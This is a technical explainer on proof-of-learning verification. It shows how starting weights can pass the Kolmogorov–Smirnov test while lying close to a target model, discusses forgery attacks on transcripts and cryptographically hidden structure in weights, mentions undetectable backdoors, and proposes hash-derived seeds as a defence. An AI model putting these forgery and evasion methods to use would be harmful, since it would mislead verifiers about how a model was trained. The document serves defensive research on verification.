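The correction weakens the test only slightly in large layers. It raises the limit from 1.63/√n to about 2.15/√n, which is 0.0215 for the layer of 10,000 weights. The finished weights in the example still fail, because their gap of 0.044 is about twice the limit. The weights from the backward experiment fail too, since 10⁻²⁸ is below any threshold a verifier might reasonably choose.

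An honest developer can also protect itself by running the test before training and drawing new starting weights if the first ones fail. This takes very little time, but the developer has to know which test the verifier will run. If the weights first fail the test after an expensive training run, it is too late to redraw them, and the verifier cannot tell from a p-value of 0.008 in one layer whether the developer cheated or had an unlucky draw.

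### Small layers and very large ones

The limit depends on the number of weights, so the test can easily detect a deviation in one layer and miss the same deviation in another. For normally distributed weights, the table gives the excess spread that would bring the gap to the uncorrected 1% limit.

| Layer | Weights | Limit on D | Excess standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of ResNet-20 | 432 | 0.078 | 39% |
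| Example layer | 10,000 | 0.016 | 7% |
| Largest layers of ResNet-20 | 36,864 | 0.0085 | 3.6% |
| Largest layers of ResNet-50 | 2,359,296 | 0.0011 | 0.4% |

In the example, a standard deviation of 0.06 revealed the finished weights, but it would usually pass the test in a layer of 432 weights. A layer needs about 1,400 weights before a gap of 0.044 reaches the limit.

The smallest block that the published code tests is the set of ten biases (offsets added to the outputs) in the last layer of ResNet-20. For ten values, the exact 1% limit is about 0.49, so almost half the curve may be wrong. An honest developer draws these biases uniformly between −0.125 and 0.125. Ten biases drawn from twice that range would usually pass, although on average half of them would lie where an honest draw could not have put them. A verifier should therefore check the permitted range separately. (The code also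 compares the curves only just before each step of the staircase and not just after it. This can understate D by up to 1/n, which is negligible in a large layer but amounts to 0.1 for ten biases.)

A developer can move its starting weights only slightly closer to its target model through such small blocks, because they contain few of the weights. The ten biases and the first layer together make up 442 of ResNet-20's 269,722 parameters.

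Very large layers have the opposite problem, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect rounding. Suppose a developer draws a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 and saves it in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training large models. Just above 1/64, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.00012 apart, and about 0.18% of the weights round to each one. Each of these numbers produces a jump in the staircase that creates a gap of about 0.0009. The limit for a matrix of this size is 0.0004, so the test would reject the weights even though the developer drew them honestly.

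Jia and colleagues also save their checkpoints in a 16-bit format to halve the storage. Rounding should not have affected their tests, because their format is eight times as fine in this range and their layers are smaller. For larger models, the verifier would have to test the weights before rounding, or round the claimed distribution in the same way and calculate new limits.

### Constant and orthogonal weights

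Some starting values are not random. Developers often set every bias to zero. Many networks contain batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, and its scales normally start at exactly 1 and its offsets at exactly 0. The standard KS limits assume a continuous distribution, so they do not apply to constants. If a verifier compared a set of zero biases with a continuous curve centred on zero, the gap would be 0.5 and any sizeable set would fail. Even ten zeros would narrowly fail, with a p-value of 0.0078.

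When the scheme sets a starting value to a constant, the verifier can check that the value matches exactly, which leaves the developer no freedom. The published code instead skips the batch-normalization values, so its initialization check would not stop a developer from submitting trained ones. ResNet-20 has 1,376 batch-normalization values, about 0.5% of its parameters.

Orthogonal initialization causes a different difficulty because the entries of the weight matrix are not independent. The developer draws a random matrix whose rows are perpendicular to one another and each have length 1. (If the matrix has more rows than columns, this holds for the columns instead.) In a large square matrix with N rows, each entry on its own is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√N, but the squares in each row must add up to exactly 1. Jia and colleagues name orthogonal initialization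 as one of the established schemes, but their code has no option for testing it.

*Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) addresses the same problem for single vectors of length 1, where the usual KS p-values do not apply. It generates 50,000 such vectors at random, computes D for each, and counts how often D is at least as large as the observed value. A verifier could do the same with random orthogonal matrices. Honestly generated matrices should have somewhat smaller gaps than the standard formula predicts, because the fixed length removes some of the random variation in spread, so the ordinary limit would be too loose. The verifier can also check directly that a square matrix is orthogonal by multiplying it by its transpose, which should give 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, apart from rounding.

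## Why can weights pass the test and still lie close to a target model?

A developer who submits starting weights claims that the values fit the stated distribution and that it drew them without regard to any model it already had. The KS test can check only the first claim, because it counts how many weights lie below each value, regardless of which weights they are.

Sorting the weights and ignoring their positions loses no information about the distribution they were drawn from, because independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to appear in any order. But the distance to a target model depends on which value is in which position.

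### The same values in a different order

Take a layer with three weights whose target values are (−0.9, 0.1, 1.2). Suppose the developer claims to have drawn the starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare the starts (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0). Both consist of the values −1, 0 and 1, so both have the same KS statistic, 0.175, and the same p-value. Their distances from the target are

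√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.24 for (−1, 0, 1)

√(1.9² + 1.1² + 1.2²) = 2.50 for (1, −1, 0)

The other four arrangements of these values lie between 1.44 and 2.91 from the target. Expanding the squared distance shows where the difference comes from. If the start has weights w and the target has weights t, then

‖W₀ − W*‖² = Σw² + Σt² − 2Σwt

The first two sums depend only on which values occur, so in the example they add up to 4.26 for every arrangement. The last sum, which the KS test cannot measure, depends on how the starting values are paired with the target values, and 2Σwt ranges from −4.2 to 4.2.

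A layer of 10,000 different values has 10,000! arrangements, or about 10^35,659, and every one of them gets the same p-value. (Very few of these shuffles amount to reordering a network's hidden units. Shuffling individual weights generally produces a different model.)

Replacing the KS test with another test of the marginal distribution would not help, because rearranging the weights does not change their mean, variance, histogram or Anderson–Darling statistic. Testing each layer separately stops a developer from moving values between layers, but the developer can still rearrange them within each layer.

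### Three distances in a layer of 10,000 weights

How much closeness does this blindness allow? The layer used earlier to illustrate the KS test gives an idea. Its 10,000 weights should start with a standard deviation σ₀ of 0.05, and the target's weights have a standard deviation σ₁ of 0.06. If both sets have mean zero, the typical distance between them is

d = √(n · (σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁))

where n is the number of weights and ρ is the correlation between starting and target values in the same positions. The table compares three cases.

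| Relation of the start to the target | ρ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated random start | 0 | 7.8 |
| Honest start, if training changed it independently of its values | 0.83 | 3.3 |
| Closest arrangement that the two distributions allow | 1 | 1.0 |

The first distance assumes only that the start is independent of the target. The squared distance is then n(σ₀² + σ₁²) = 10,000 × (0.0025 + 0.0036) = 61, which gives a distance of about 7.8. In a layer of this size, the distance varies little between random starts, and about 95% of them lie between 7.7 and 7.9 from a given target. The probability of drawing one within 3.3 is below 1 in 10^2,500.

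The second distance is between the target and the start from which an honest run reached it. If the changes made by training are uncorrelated with the starting values, the two variances add up to the target's variance, so the changes have a variance of 0.0036 − 0.0025 = 0.0011. Over 10,000 weights, the distance is √(10,000 × 0.0011) = √11, or about 3.3.

This assumption simplifies the calculation, but it is doubtful for many real runs because an ℓ2 penalty continually shrinks the starting values. If a fraction a of each starting value survives in the target, and the rest of the target is uncorrelated with the start, the squared distance becomes n(σ₁² + (1 − 2a)σ₀²). With a = 0.5, the distance is 6.0. With a = 0.04, roughly the fraction that would survive the penalty in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, it is 7.7, so the honest start is hardly closer to the target than an unrelated start.

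The third distance comes from the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution have to move, at the least, to turn into another. Take two starting values a < b and two target values c < d. Pairing the smaller with the smaller and the larger with the larger always gives a total squared distance that is no greater than the crossed pairing gives:

[(a − d)² + (b − c)²] − [(a − c)² + (b − d)²] = 2(b − a)(d − c) ≥ 0

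Uncrossing pairs until none are left puts both lists in the same order, so no arrangement can be closer than that one. In terms of the two cumulative curves, F for the start and G for the target,

W₂² = ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))² du

The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves, while W₂ is the root mean square of the horizontal gaps. For two normal distributions with the same mean, each horizontal gap is proportional to the difference in standard deviation, so W₂ is |σ₁ − σ₀| = 0.01 per weight. Multiplying by √10,000 gives 1.0 for the layer of 10,000 weights. Random variation in those weights adds only about 0.01.

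This figure assumes that both sets of weights are normal with mean zero, that nothing restricts their arrangement, and that the starting weights fit the claimed distribution exactly. The KS test does not require an exact fit. In a layer of this size, starting weights can pass with a standard deviation of up to about 0.0535, which lowers the minimum distance to 0.65, and weights that deviate slightly from a normal distribution could be even closer. Starting weights can therefore pass the test at about an eighth of the distance from the target that unrelated weights would have, or less.

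An honest run would end only 1.0 from its start if training had done little more than multiply every weight by 1.2. (The verifier has both sets of weights, so it could calculate ρ for itself, but the KS test makes no use of the target.)

Larger layers make the KS test more sensitive to the wrong distribution but no better at detecting the wrong arrangement. With 100 times as many weights, all three distances grow tenfold, so their ratios stay the same. Adding layers does not change the ratios either. For twenty such layers together, the distances are 34.9, 14.8 and 4.5.

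Measurements on real networks support treating separately trained models as nearly unrelated. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) trained ResNet-20 repeatedly on CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights and the sampling of the data. The finished weight vectors each had length 55.5 and were on average 71.5 apart. Perpendicular vectors of that length would be 78.5 apart, so the cosine between two finished models is about 0.17. Part of this overlap may come from batch-normalization scales, which tend to be positive in every run.

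### What a p-value assumes

The p-value formula applies only to a sample drawn at random. If someone selected the sample instead, the formula still produces a number, but that number is no longer the probability that the process used would give a result at least as extreme.

Whether selection distorts the p-value depends on what the developer selects for. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 starts and submits the one with the highest p-value in a particular layer. That p-value will average 0.999, although it is not evidence of a better draw. If the developer instead selects for closeness to a target among arrangements of the same values, every candidate has the same p-value, so the selection doesn't affect it. A verifier could collect p-values from hundreds of such layers and find them spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for honestly initialized layers.

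How much a pass should reassure the verifier depends on how often dishonestly chosen weights pass, so a p-value of 0.6 does not mean the weights have a 60% chance of being random. Suppose honest starting weights pass 99% of the time, and the verifier initially sees a 10% chance that a developer chose its weights instead of drawing them at random. If all developers who choose their weights make sure they pass, a pass raises that chance slightly, to 10.1%. If half of them carelessly submit weights that always fail, a pass lowers it to 5.3%. The test is worth running because it catches the careless developers and takes almost no effort.

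### Does a false transcript cost as much as training?

Jia and colleagues used the KS test as one part of their argument that forging a proof takes at least as much work as training the model. They considered two ways an adversary might use its knowledge of the final weights: working backwards from them or training towards them.

When an adversary works backwards, checking even one candidate for the earlier weights requires computing a gradient, so reversing a whole run takes at least as much computation as training. Larger backward steps would shorten the record, but when Jia and colleagues tried them in 35 repeated experiments on a small digit classifier, the reported steps soon stopped being reproducible at learning rates above 0.0001. On ResNet-20, the error was 0.048 of the reference distance for 50 backward steps, compared with 0.001 for single steps of honest training.

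Training towards the target fails because the adversary cannot hide it. The adversary could add a term to the loss that pulls the weights towards the target, but it would have to report that term, including the target, to the verifier. If it left the term out of the report, the verifier could not reproduce the training steps.

Jia and colleagues conclude in their abstract that an adversary must do at least as much work as gradient descent. In the body of the paper, they offer the claim about reversing a run only as a conjecture, because they knew of no way to prove it, and they limit it to numerical root-finding. They also count the work of steps that the adversary computes, but a verifier accepts any reported checkpoint within the tolerance, so an adversary may be able to report a step without computing it.

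Choi and colleagues report that work published in 2022 by Rui Zhang and colleagues exploited the choice of starting weights despite statistical checks. Choi and colleagues describe these checks as "sufficiently loose" to permit this.

Fang and colleagues, a team of eight that includes all seven people who wrote the 2021 paper, replied that the 2022 result depended on loose settings. On CIFAR-100, the 2022 experiments compared checkpoints 100 steps apart and accepted an error of 0.1, or a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. Fang and colleagues say that the verifier, not the prover, must set the interval between checkpoints. When they made both the interval and the tolerance ten times smaller, the attack no longer worked.

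The objection is partly right. At a tolerance of 0.1, the accepted errors of ten segments would span the distance between two unrelated models if they all pointed the same way. No sensible verifier should allow that. But reducing both the tolerance and the checkpoint interval tenfold does not remove the problem. A run of 78,000 steps with a checkpoint every ten steps has 7,800 segments, and at a tolerance of 0.01 their errors could still add up to 78 times the distance between two unrelated models.

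Fang and colleagues found attacks on their own scheme that take less computation. The attacks exploit the fixed tolerance and the predictable choice of segments to check. In one set of experiments, the verifier re-executed every reported update with a tolerance of 0.008 and still accepted the false records. These attacks did not need specially chosen starting weights, so securing the starting weights alone would not stop them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove such a scheme robust, because doing so would require answering open questions about how deep networks train.

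The two sides disagree less than it seems. The objection about loose settings concerns the training steps after initialization, and whether a complete forgery would survive re-execution. Even if the objection is right, an attacker can still choose starting weights that pass the KS test, because the test ignores how the weights are arranged. This follows from how the test is calculated and doesn't depend on the results of the 2022 experiments.

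Later schemes still rely on claims about the resources a forger needs. *PoLO* (2025), which embeds a chain of hidden markers in the model during training, reports that forging its proof takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources of producing an honest one. At the lower end, a forger needs only 10% more than an honest developer. Like the 2021 claim, these figures depend on which attacks the researchers thought to try.

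Other recent designs change what the verifier knows or when it checks. In *PoTS* (2025), the prover includes its starting weights in the proof, and an auditor checks training steps during the run. The auditor sets its threshold from the spread of its own randomized runs, which is better founded than a rule of thumb. Early checking also gives the prover less time to fit a record to the result, unless it trained the target privately beforehand. Liu and Sharma let the trainer control the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, but assume that a trusted verifier has the full starting state. The verifier then knows which weights the run began from, but can't tell whether they were random unless it helped choose them.

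### The steps that remain

A start near the target is still not the target. The prover has to report training steps that lead the rest of the way, and the verifier can re-execute them. Suppose the remaining distance is D and the next step has length s, at an angle φ to the direction of the target. The new distance D′ satisfies

D′² = D² − 2Ds·cos φ + s²

The step therefore reduces the distance only if cos φ is greater than s/(2D). In the layer of 10,000 weights, a step of length 0.1 from an unrelated start, 7.8 away, needs a cosine above 0.0064. An arbitrary direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 or −0.01, so about a quarter of arbitrary steps would reduce the distance. From the near start, 1.0 away, a step of the same length has to be aimed more accurately, with a cosine above 0.05, which practically never happens by chance.

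Genuine training steps do not seem to move a model toward somebody else's model. Fang and colleagues started models from new random weights and tested, for each training example separately, whether a step on it would bring the model closer to the target. None did, either at the start or after 200 epochs of training on labels from the target model. Since the gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its examples, they infer that reordering the data is unlikely to bring a training run to the target.

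That inference has a gap, because a step on one example can point slightly towards the target and still increase the distance if it is too long. Averaging over a batch makes the step much shorter and may keep that direction, so a batch could in principle move the weights closer even when every single example moves them further away. More importantly for initialization attacks, the models in this experiment started from unrelated weights. The theorem on subliminal learning gives a reason to expect a different result when the starting weights are already close to the target.

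Fang and colleagues also tried to construct data that would lead training to the target, and found that reducing the distance to it often conflicted with reducing the training loss. They argue that data is poorly suited to steering weights because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of only 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000 components. But a batch of 128 pictures contains 393,216 numbers, more than the update has, so the count alone doesn't rule out steering weights with data. The restriction to whole numbers may be the bigger obstacle.

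How strict re-execution is depends on the tolerance, and Fang and colleagues suggest a relative one. If g is the reported movement and g′ the repeated one, the verifier accepts the segment only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

This limits the angle between the two movements as well as the difference in length. By the cosine rule, the cosine of the angle must be greater than 1 − α²/2. The movements must therefore point within 60° of each other when α = 1, and within 5.7° when α = 0.1. Fang and colleagues report that α = 1 stopped every attack then known, including their own, but they have no proof that it would stop future attacks. The 60° limit is loose, since a movement of the right length could pass with a component in the honest direction barely more than half that length.

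Re-execution is expensive, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper check that needs no retraining. Models temporarily fit recent training examples better than comparable text they have not seen. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, average memorization of each stretch of data peaked at the checkpoint directly after training on it. Fake checkpoints that Choi and colleagues made by averaging two real ones lacked this peak, and losses on 1% of the data were enough to reveal it. At that sampling rate, they estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used for training. An attacker who filled the gap between a near start and the target with invented checkpoints would therefore fail this check, even if the gap was small. The effect is weaker towards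 the end of training, when the learning rate falls, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on language models. Image classifiers such as ResNet-20, which see the same pictures 200 times, may need a different version of the check. Choi and colleagues also did not test initialization attacks, because they prevent them by deriving the starting weights from a seed.

Starting weights at the minimum distance would have another weakness, which the verifier could find by running the model. In the example, each starting weight would be about five-sixths of the corresponding target weight. A network of rectifier layers without offsets gives the same answers when every layer shrinks by a constant factor, because this only scales its outputs. Such a network would therefore classify pictures as well as the finished model before its first training step, while a randomly initialized one would do no better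 than chance. Checking for sudden jumps in the loss, as Choi and colleagues' protocol does, would not expose it, because the loss would be low from the beginning.

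## Could stronger randomness tests close the gap?

The KS test misses deliberately chosen starting weights because it ignores their order. Other tests do consider order, and a verifier can run many of them with little computation. The verifier can also compare the starting weights with the finished weights, since the transcript contains both.

### Tests that use the order of the weights

Serial correlation measures how closely each weight resembles the next one in the list. For n weights with mean zero, it is

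r = Σ w_i · w_(i+1) / Σ w_i²

For 10,000 independent weights, r is typically within about 0.01 of zero. The test detects sorted lists, repeated blocks, and the smooth patterns that training often leaves in the first filters of an image classifier, where neighbouring weights belong to neighbouring pixels. It is much weaker in the middle of a network, where the order of the units is arbitrary, so adjacent units in a trained layer are on average no more alike than any other two.

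The verifier can instead compare every row of the weight matrix with every other row. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how structure develops during training, uses the cosines between all pairs of rows. If the 10,000 weights of the example layer form a 100 × 100 matrix, there are 4,950 pairs, and the cosine between two honestly initialized rows is typically about 0.1, positive or negative.

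Singular values summarize the whole matrix at once. They are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how they spread when the entries are independent. For a large m × n matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ, practically all of them lie between

σ · |√m − √n| and σ · (√m + √n)

For the example layer, with σ = 0.05, this range runs from 0 to 1. The upper limit is slightly inexact for a matrix this small. The largest singular value of an honest draw is about 0.98, and it exceeds 1.03 about 1% of the time.

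This test can find structure that the KS test misses. Suppose training has added a single pattern to the matrix, which raises or lowers each weight by 0.01 according to its row and column. The standard deviation grows by 2%, but the KS test rejects a layer of this size only when the growth reaches about 7%. The small changes line up in one direction, however, so the largest singular value rises to about 1.25. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, falls from about 26 to 17. A pattern less than half as strong would not stand out from the ordinary singular values.

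The test may therefore detect a start that copies the target's arrangement. In the closest arrangement described earlier, each starting weight is about five-sixths of its target. If the target has a singular value of 2.0, the start has one of about 1.7, which no honest draw would produce. However, the singular value of 2.0 contributes only 4 of the target's squared length of 36, and the test places no comparable restriction on the rest. It also doesn't check the singular vectors. Rotating the matrix can greatly change its distance to a target without changing any singular value.

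Training also creates relations between layers, which a test of one matrix at a time can't detect. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) scores how well a network's matrices fit together and counts how often the score identifies the right pairs. In networks with 24 blocks, the score identified at most 2.1% of pairs before training under any of seven initialization schemes. After training, it identified 93–100% under six of the schemes but only 13% under the seventh, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, because the blocks had shrunk until they contributed almost nothing. A verifier could reject starting weights whose layers already fit together. But these experiments compared honest starting weights with honestly trained networks, so the detection rates may not carry over to starting weights that an attacker has prepared.

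The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a well-known battery of general randomness tests, SP 800-22, for random number generators used in cryptography. Its 15 tests work on a string of bits, so the verifier would first convert each weight to a uniform number and write it in binary. The tests check properties such as the number of ones, the lengths of runs of equal bits, and periodic patterns. They are good at exposing a broken generator but would probably miss the pattern of ±0.01 above, which is visible only when the numbers are arranged as the network uses them. Honest weights might also fail if the verifier used more binary digits than the storage format preserves. The verifier would also have to correct for running 15 tests, as it does for testing many layers.

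Tests that examine only the starting weights have a more basic limit, because every honest start is close to some possible model. In the example layer, a model with the same weights multiplied by 1.2 is only 1.0 away. A test that rejected every start near a possible target would reject every start, so the verifier has to use the actual target.

### Comparing the start with the finished weights

The natural measure is the correlation ρ between starting and finished weights in the same positions. If both sets have mean zero, with starting weights w and finished weights t,

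ρ = Σ w_i · t_i / √(Σ w_i² · Σ t_i²)

For 10,000 weights and an unrelated start, ρ is 0 ± 0.01. If this were true of all honest starts, the verifier could reject any start with ρ above 0.03. A start that passed would then be at least about 7.7 from the target, hardly closer than an unrelated start, which is 7.8 away.

Honest training begins at the start, though, and may preserve much of it. Suppose the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, the finished ones have 0.06, and the change made by training is independent of the start. The covariance between start and finish is then just the variance of the start, so

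ρ = 0.05² / (0.05 × 0.06) = 0.83

with a sampling error of only 0.003. The verifier has to accept this value, or it would reject the honest developer. A chosen start with the same correlation passes too, and it is just as close to the target as the honest one. The verifier could still set an upper limit of, say, 0.9, which would exclude the closest arrangement. It could not tell from a correlation of 0.83 alone whether the start led to the target or the target led to the start.

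The test's usefulness therefore depends on how much correlation honest training leaves, and that amount is probably quite different for large language models.

### How much of the start survives training

Weight decay gradually removes the starting values, like the ℓ2 penalty described earlier. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, write out the effect for AdamW, a common training algorithm for language models. The finished weights are a sum of all the updates, each shrunk by the decay that followed it, plus the starting weights multiplied by

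a = (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tλ) ≈ exp(−λ · Σ η_i)

where η_i is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), λ is typically 0.1 for language models. With an average learning rate of 0.0003, the starting values shrink by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every 33,000 steps. The next table applies this to the example layer. It assumes that the finished weights still have a standard deviation of 0.06 and that the updates are uncorrelated with the start.

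| Training run | Share of the start that survives | Honest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 100% | 0.83 |
| 18,000 steps, as in the GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues | 58% | 0.49 |
| The CIFAR-10 settings of Liu and colleagues | 4% | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 steps | practically none | 0.00 |

(The second and fourth rows use the learning rate and decay from the paragraph above, which need not be those of any particular model.)

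Bordt and colleagues calculated how much weight decay shrinks early contributions to the weights under three training schedules. In a model with 124 million parameters, a noticeable part of the starting weights survives to the end of training. In OLMo-7B, the contributions from the first 40% of training decay to zero, so the starting weights' contribution must too. The same happens to the first 10% in Llama 3 405B, if its developers used a weight decay of 0.1, as Bordt and colleagues assume.

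The correlation test is much more useful for such long runs. The verifier can calculate from the reported schedule how much of the starting weights should survive. If the schedule should have erased them and the correlation is still 0.8, something is wrong with the transcript. But the prover chooses the schedule and could report a short run with little decay, so the verifier would have to require settings under which the starting weights fade. Some layers or biases may also be exempt from decay.

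These figures describe only the starting weights' direct contribution. The updates could reproduce some of the starting pattern, so measured correlations might be higher than the formula gives. The starting weights may also have affected the result even if the correlation is near zero. Frankle and colleagues found that the first few percent of training can determine which region an image classifier ends in, and shrinking the starting weights' contribution later doesn't by itself undo that.

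Experiments on image classifiers suggest that decay isn't the only way a network loses the influence of its starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small ResNet-9 network from starting weights that differed in scale by a factor of up to 25. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128, every run fitted the training images almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. The length of the finished weights still depended on the length of the starting ones. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the spread in accuracy.

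Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, reduced the spread to 4.3 percentage points without weight decay. Plain gradient descent with a higher learning rate and an ℓ2 penalty reduced it to 0.3 points, and a well-tuned standard recipe eliminated it. Das and colleagues measured the effect of the starting weights' scale, so their results don't establish what correlation a verifier should expect. But they show that the number of training steps predicts that correlation poorly.

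Weights move much less late in a training run than early on. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that, late in training, the weights of the language model Olmo-3-7B moved by 0.027 times the length of the weight vector over 814 steps and 0.156 times over 100,814 steps, so 124 times as many steps moved them less than six times as far. If the vector's length hardly changed, two checkpoints 100,814 steps apart still had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. A similarity that high between the start and end of a whole transcript would be easier to explain if the run had begun from trained weights than from random ones.

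A few weights keep their initial direction throughout training. Tang and colleagues used Pythia models with room for 50,304 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model works with), but the tokenizer uses only the first 50,277. An input row for a token that never occurs receives no gradient, so weight decay can shrink it but not change its direction. Apart from rounding, the row's starting and final values should have a correlation of 1. The verifier can use this to check, with little computation, that the reported starting weights belong to the run, but the check covers only a tiny part of the model and a careful prover would pass it.

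A trained model's behaviour can also reflect its starting weights. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 random sequences to an untrained GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion parameters. With one seed, the model predicted the same token after 6.35% of the sequences, and with another, the most frequent prediction was a different token, at 10.2%. If the model predicted every token in its vocabulary of about 50,000 equally often, each would appear 0.002% of the time. Li and colleagues report that traces of these biases persist through training, and they use them to distinguish models that differ only in their seed.

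Other evidence suggests that some of these differences fade during training. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers could identify which of several models had written a text even when the models differed only in their starting weights or data order, but the models became more alike as training continued to a trillion tokens. The two studies use different signals, so both may be right. A verifier can use a persistent fingerprint to detect starting weights that have no connection to the finished model, but weights chosen for their closeness to that model might well carry the right fingerprint.

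### Structure that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that any test could detect every kind of hidden structure in the starting weights.

Many encryption schemes rely on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Someone picks a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many linear equations about it, each with a small error. All the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Ordinary elimination would recover the secret if the equations had no errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover it when they do.

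Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, define a version with real numbers. Draw a vector y from the standard normal distribution in n dimensions, pick a secret direction v of length 1, and compute

z = γ · ⟨y, v⟩ + noise of width β, keeping only the part after the decimal point

Here ⟨y, v⟩ is the component of y along v. The vectors for which z is close to a whole number lie in thin parallel layers stacked along v, about 1/γ apart and about β/γ thick. In every direction perpendicular to v, they follow the normal distribution. Bruna and colleagues call the layers "Gaussian pancakes".

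In 100 dimensions, for example, γ could be 20 and β could be 0.1. The layers are then 0.05 apart, about an eighth of the standard deviation in the units used here, and the thickness of each layer is a tenth of that distance. Anyone who knows v can project the vectors onto it and immediately find the gaps, but the vectors look normal to anyone who doesn't.

The theorem requires γ to be at least 2√n and γ/β to grow no faster than a power of n. Under these conditions, an efficient algorithm for distinguishing the layered vectors from normal ones would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximately solving the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. (A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one such problem is to find its shortest non-zero vector.) Most cryptographers assume that no such quantum algorithm exists. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) also supports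 the conclusion that the vectors are hard to distinguish, based on the assumption that ordinary LWE is hard.

The problem is hard only with both the noise and the tight spacing. Bruna and colleagues give an efficient method for the version without noise, and show that a simple calculation with the covariances of the samples finds v in time of order exp(γ²), which is fast for widely spaced layers but infeasible at γ = 20. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with n, so it doesn't establish exactly how hard the problem is in 100 dimensions.

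Suppose the rows of a weight matrix are layered vectors of this kind. The KS test, the singular value check and SP 800-22 are all efficient algorithms. If any of them, or any efficient test invented later, reliably rejected such matrices while accepting normal ones, it would solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. So if the problem is intractable, a verifier that receives only the weights can't establish that they contain no hidden structure, however many efficient tests it runs. Relatedly, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in some kinds of model so that no efficient inspection finds it.

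The result doesn't show that a developer could use this method to hide that the starting weights are near a given target. The problem is hard only because the direction is secret, but a verifier checking a transcript already has the target and can quickly measure its distance from the starting weights.

The hidden structure is also very slight. Moving a normal vector to the nearest layer turns it into a layered one, and in the example this distance is at most about 0.025. The vector's length is about 4, so the move changes its distance to any target by at most about 0.6% of that length. Bruna and colleagues extend the theorem to many hidden directions at once, which can increase the separation between the clusters to about 1, but this also becomes small relative to the vector's length as the number of dimensions grows. The starts that would help a prover are much more unusual. In the example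 layer, they reduce the distance to the target from 7.8 to 3.3 or less.

Finally, the theorem concerns a direction picked at random, while a prover needs a start close to one particular model and must also pass re-execution. Showing that an efficient verifier who knows the target can't recognize starts chosen for that purpose would require a separate proof, as would showing that it always can.

### Weights with a short description

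Suppose two developers submit the same 10,000 numbers, but one drew them at random and the other chose them to suit a finished model. No test of the numbers alone can distinguish the two cases, because its input is the same in both. Whether the numbers are random depends on how the developer produced them, so the verifier needs evidence about that process.

A seed provides such evidence because it is a very short description of the weights. The 10,000 weights take up 160,000 bits when stored at 16 bits each. The bell curve makes some values more common than others, so a good compression program could reduce a truly random draw to about 105,000 bits, but on average no further. Describing weights from a generator takes only the seed, perhaps 256 bits, and the generator's public code.

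Almost no other list of weights has a description this short, because there are only 2^256 seeds of 256 bits, or about 10^77, and around 2^105,000 typical honest draws. The length of the shortest program that prints a given list is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and no algorithm can calculate it in general. Weights from a good generator look like a true random draw by every practical test, so a verifier who receives only the weights has no efficient way to discover that a seed exists. But the prover knows the seed and can supply it, and the verifier can then run the generator and compare its output with the weights.

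This check restricts the starting weights far more than the statistical tests do. In the example layer, the chance that a random start lies within 3.3 of a given target is below 1 in 10^2,500. If the generator's outputs behave like random draws, the chance that any of the 10^77 seeds gives such a start is below 1 in 10^2,400. A target trained from one of these seeds is an exception, because its own start may be that close. A prover could then reuse the genuine seed and report different training data, which is why Choi and colleagues make the seed depend on the dataset.

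## How does deriving the starting weights from a seed remove the choice?

Choi and colleagues use a cryptographic hash function to make the seed depend on the training data. This is a public algorithm that condenses a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, for example, always produces 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or a file whose hash matches a number chosen in advance.

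### From the dataset to the starting weights

The prover puts its training examples in some initial order, d₁ to d_a, and computes

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is the hash function, ∘ joins strings of bits end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the prover picks. Without s_rand, a developer could train only one version of a model on each dataset. (With it, a prover can try about 4.3 billion seeds per dataset and keep the one it likes best.)

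Two public pseudorandom generators then expand the seed:

W₀ = G_r(s) and S = G_p(s)

G_r produces the starting weights, and G_p produces the order in which the model sees the examples. The prover can hold out the last examples in this order for the memorization check, so it doesn't choose those either.

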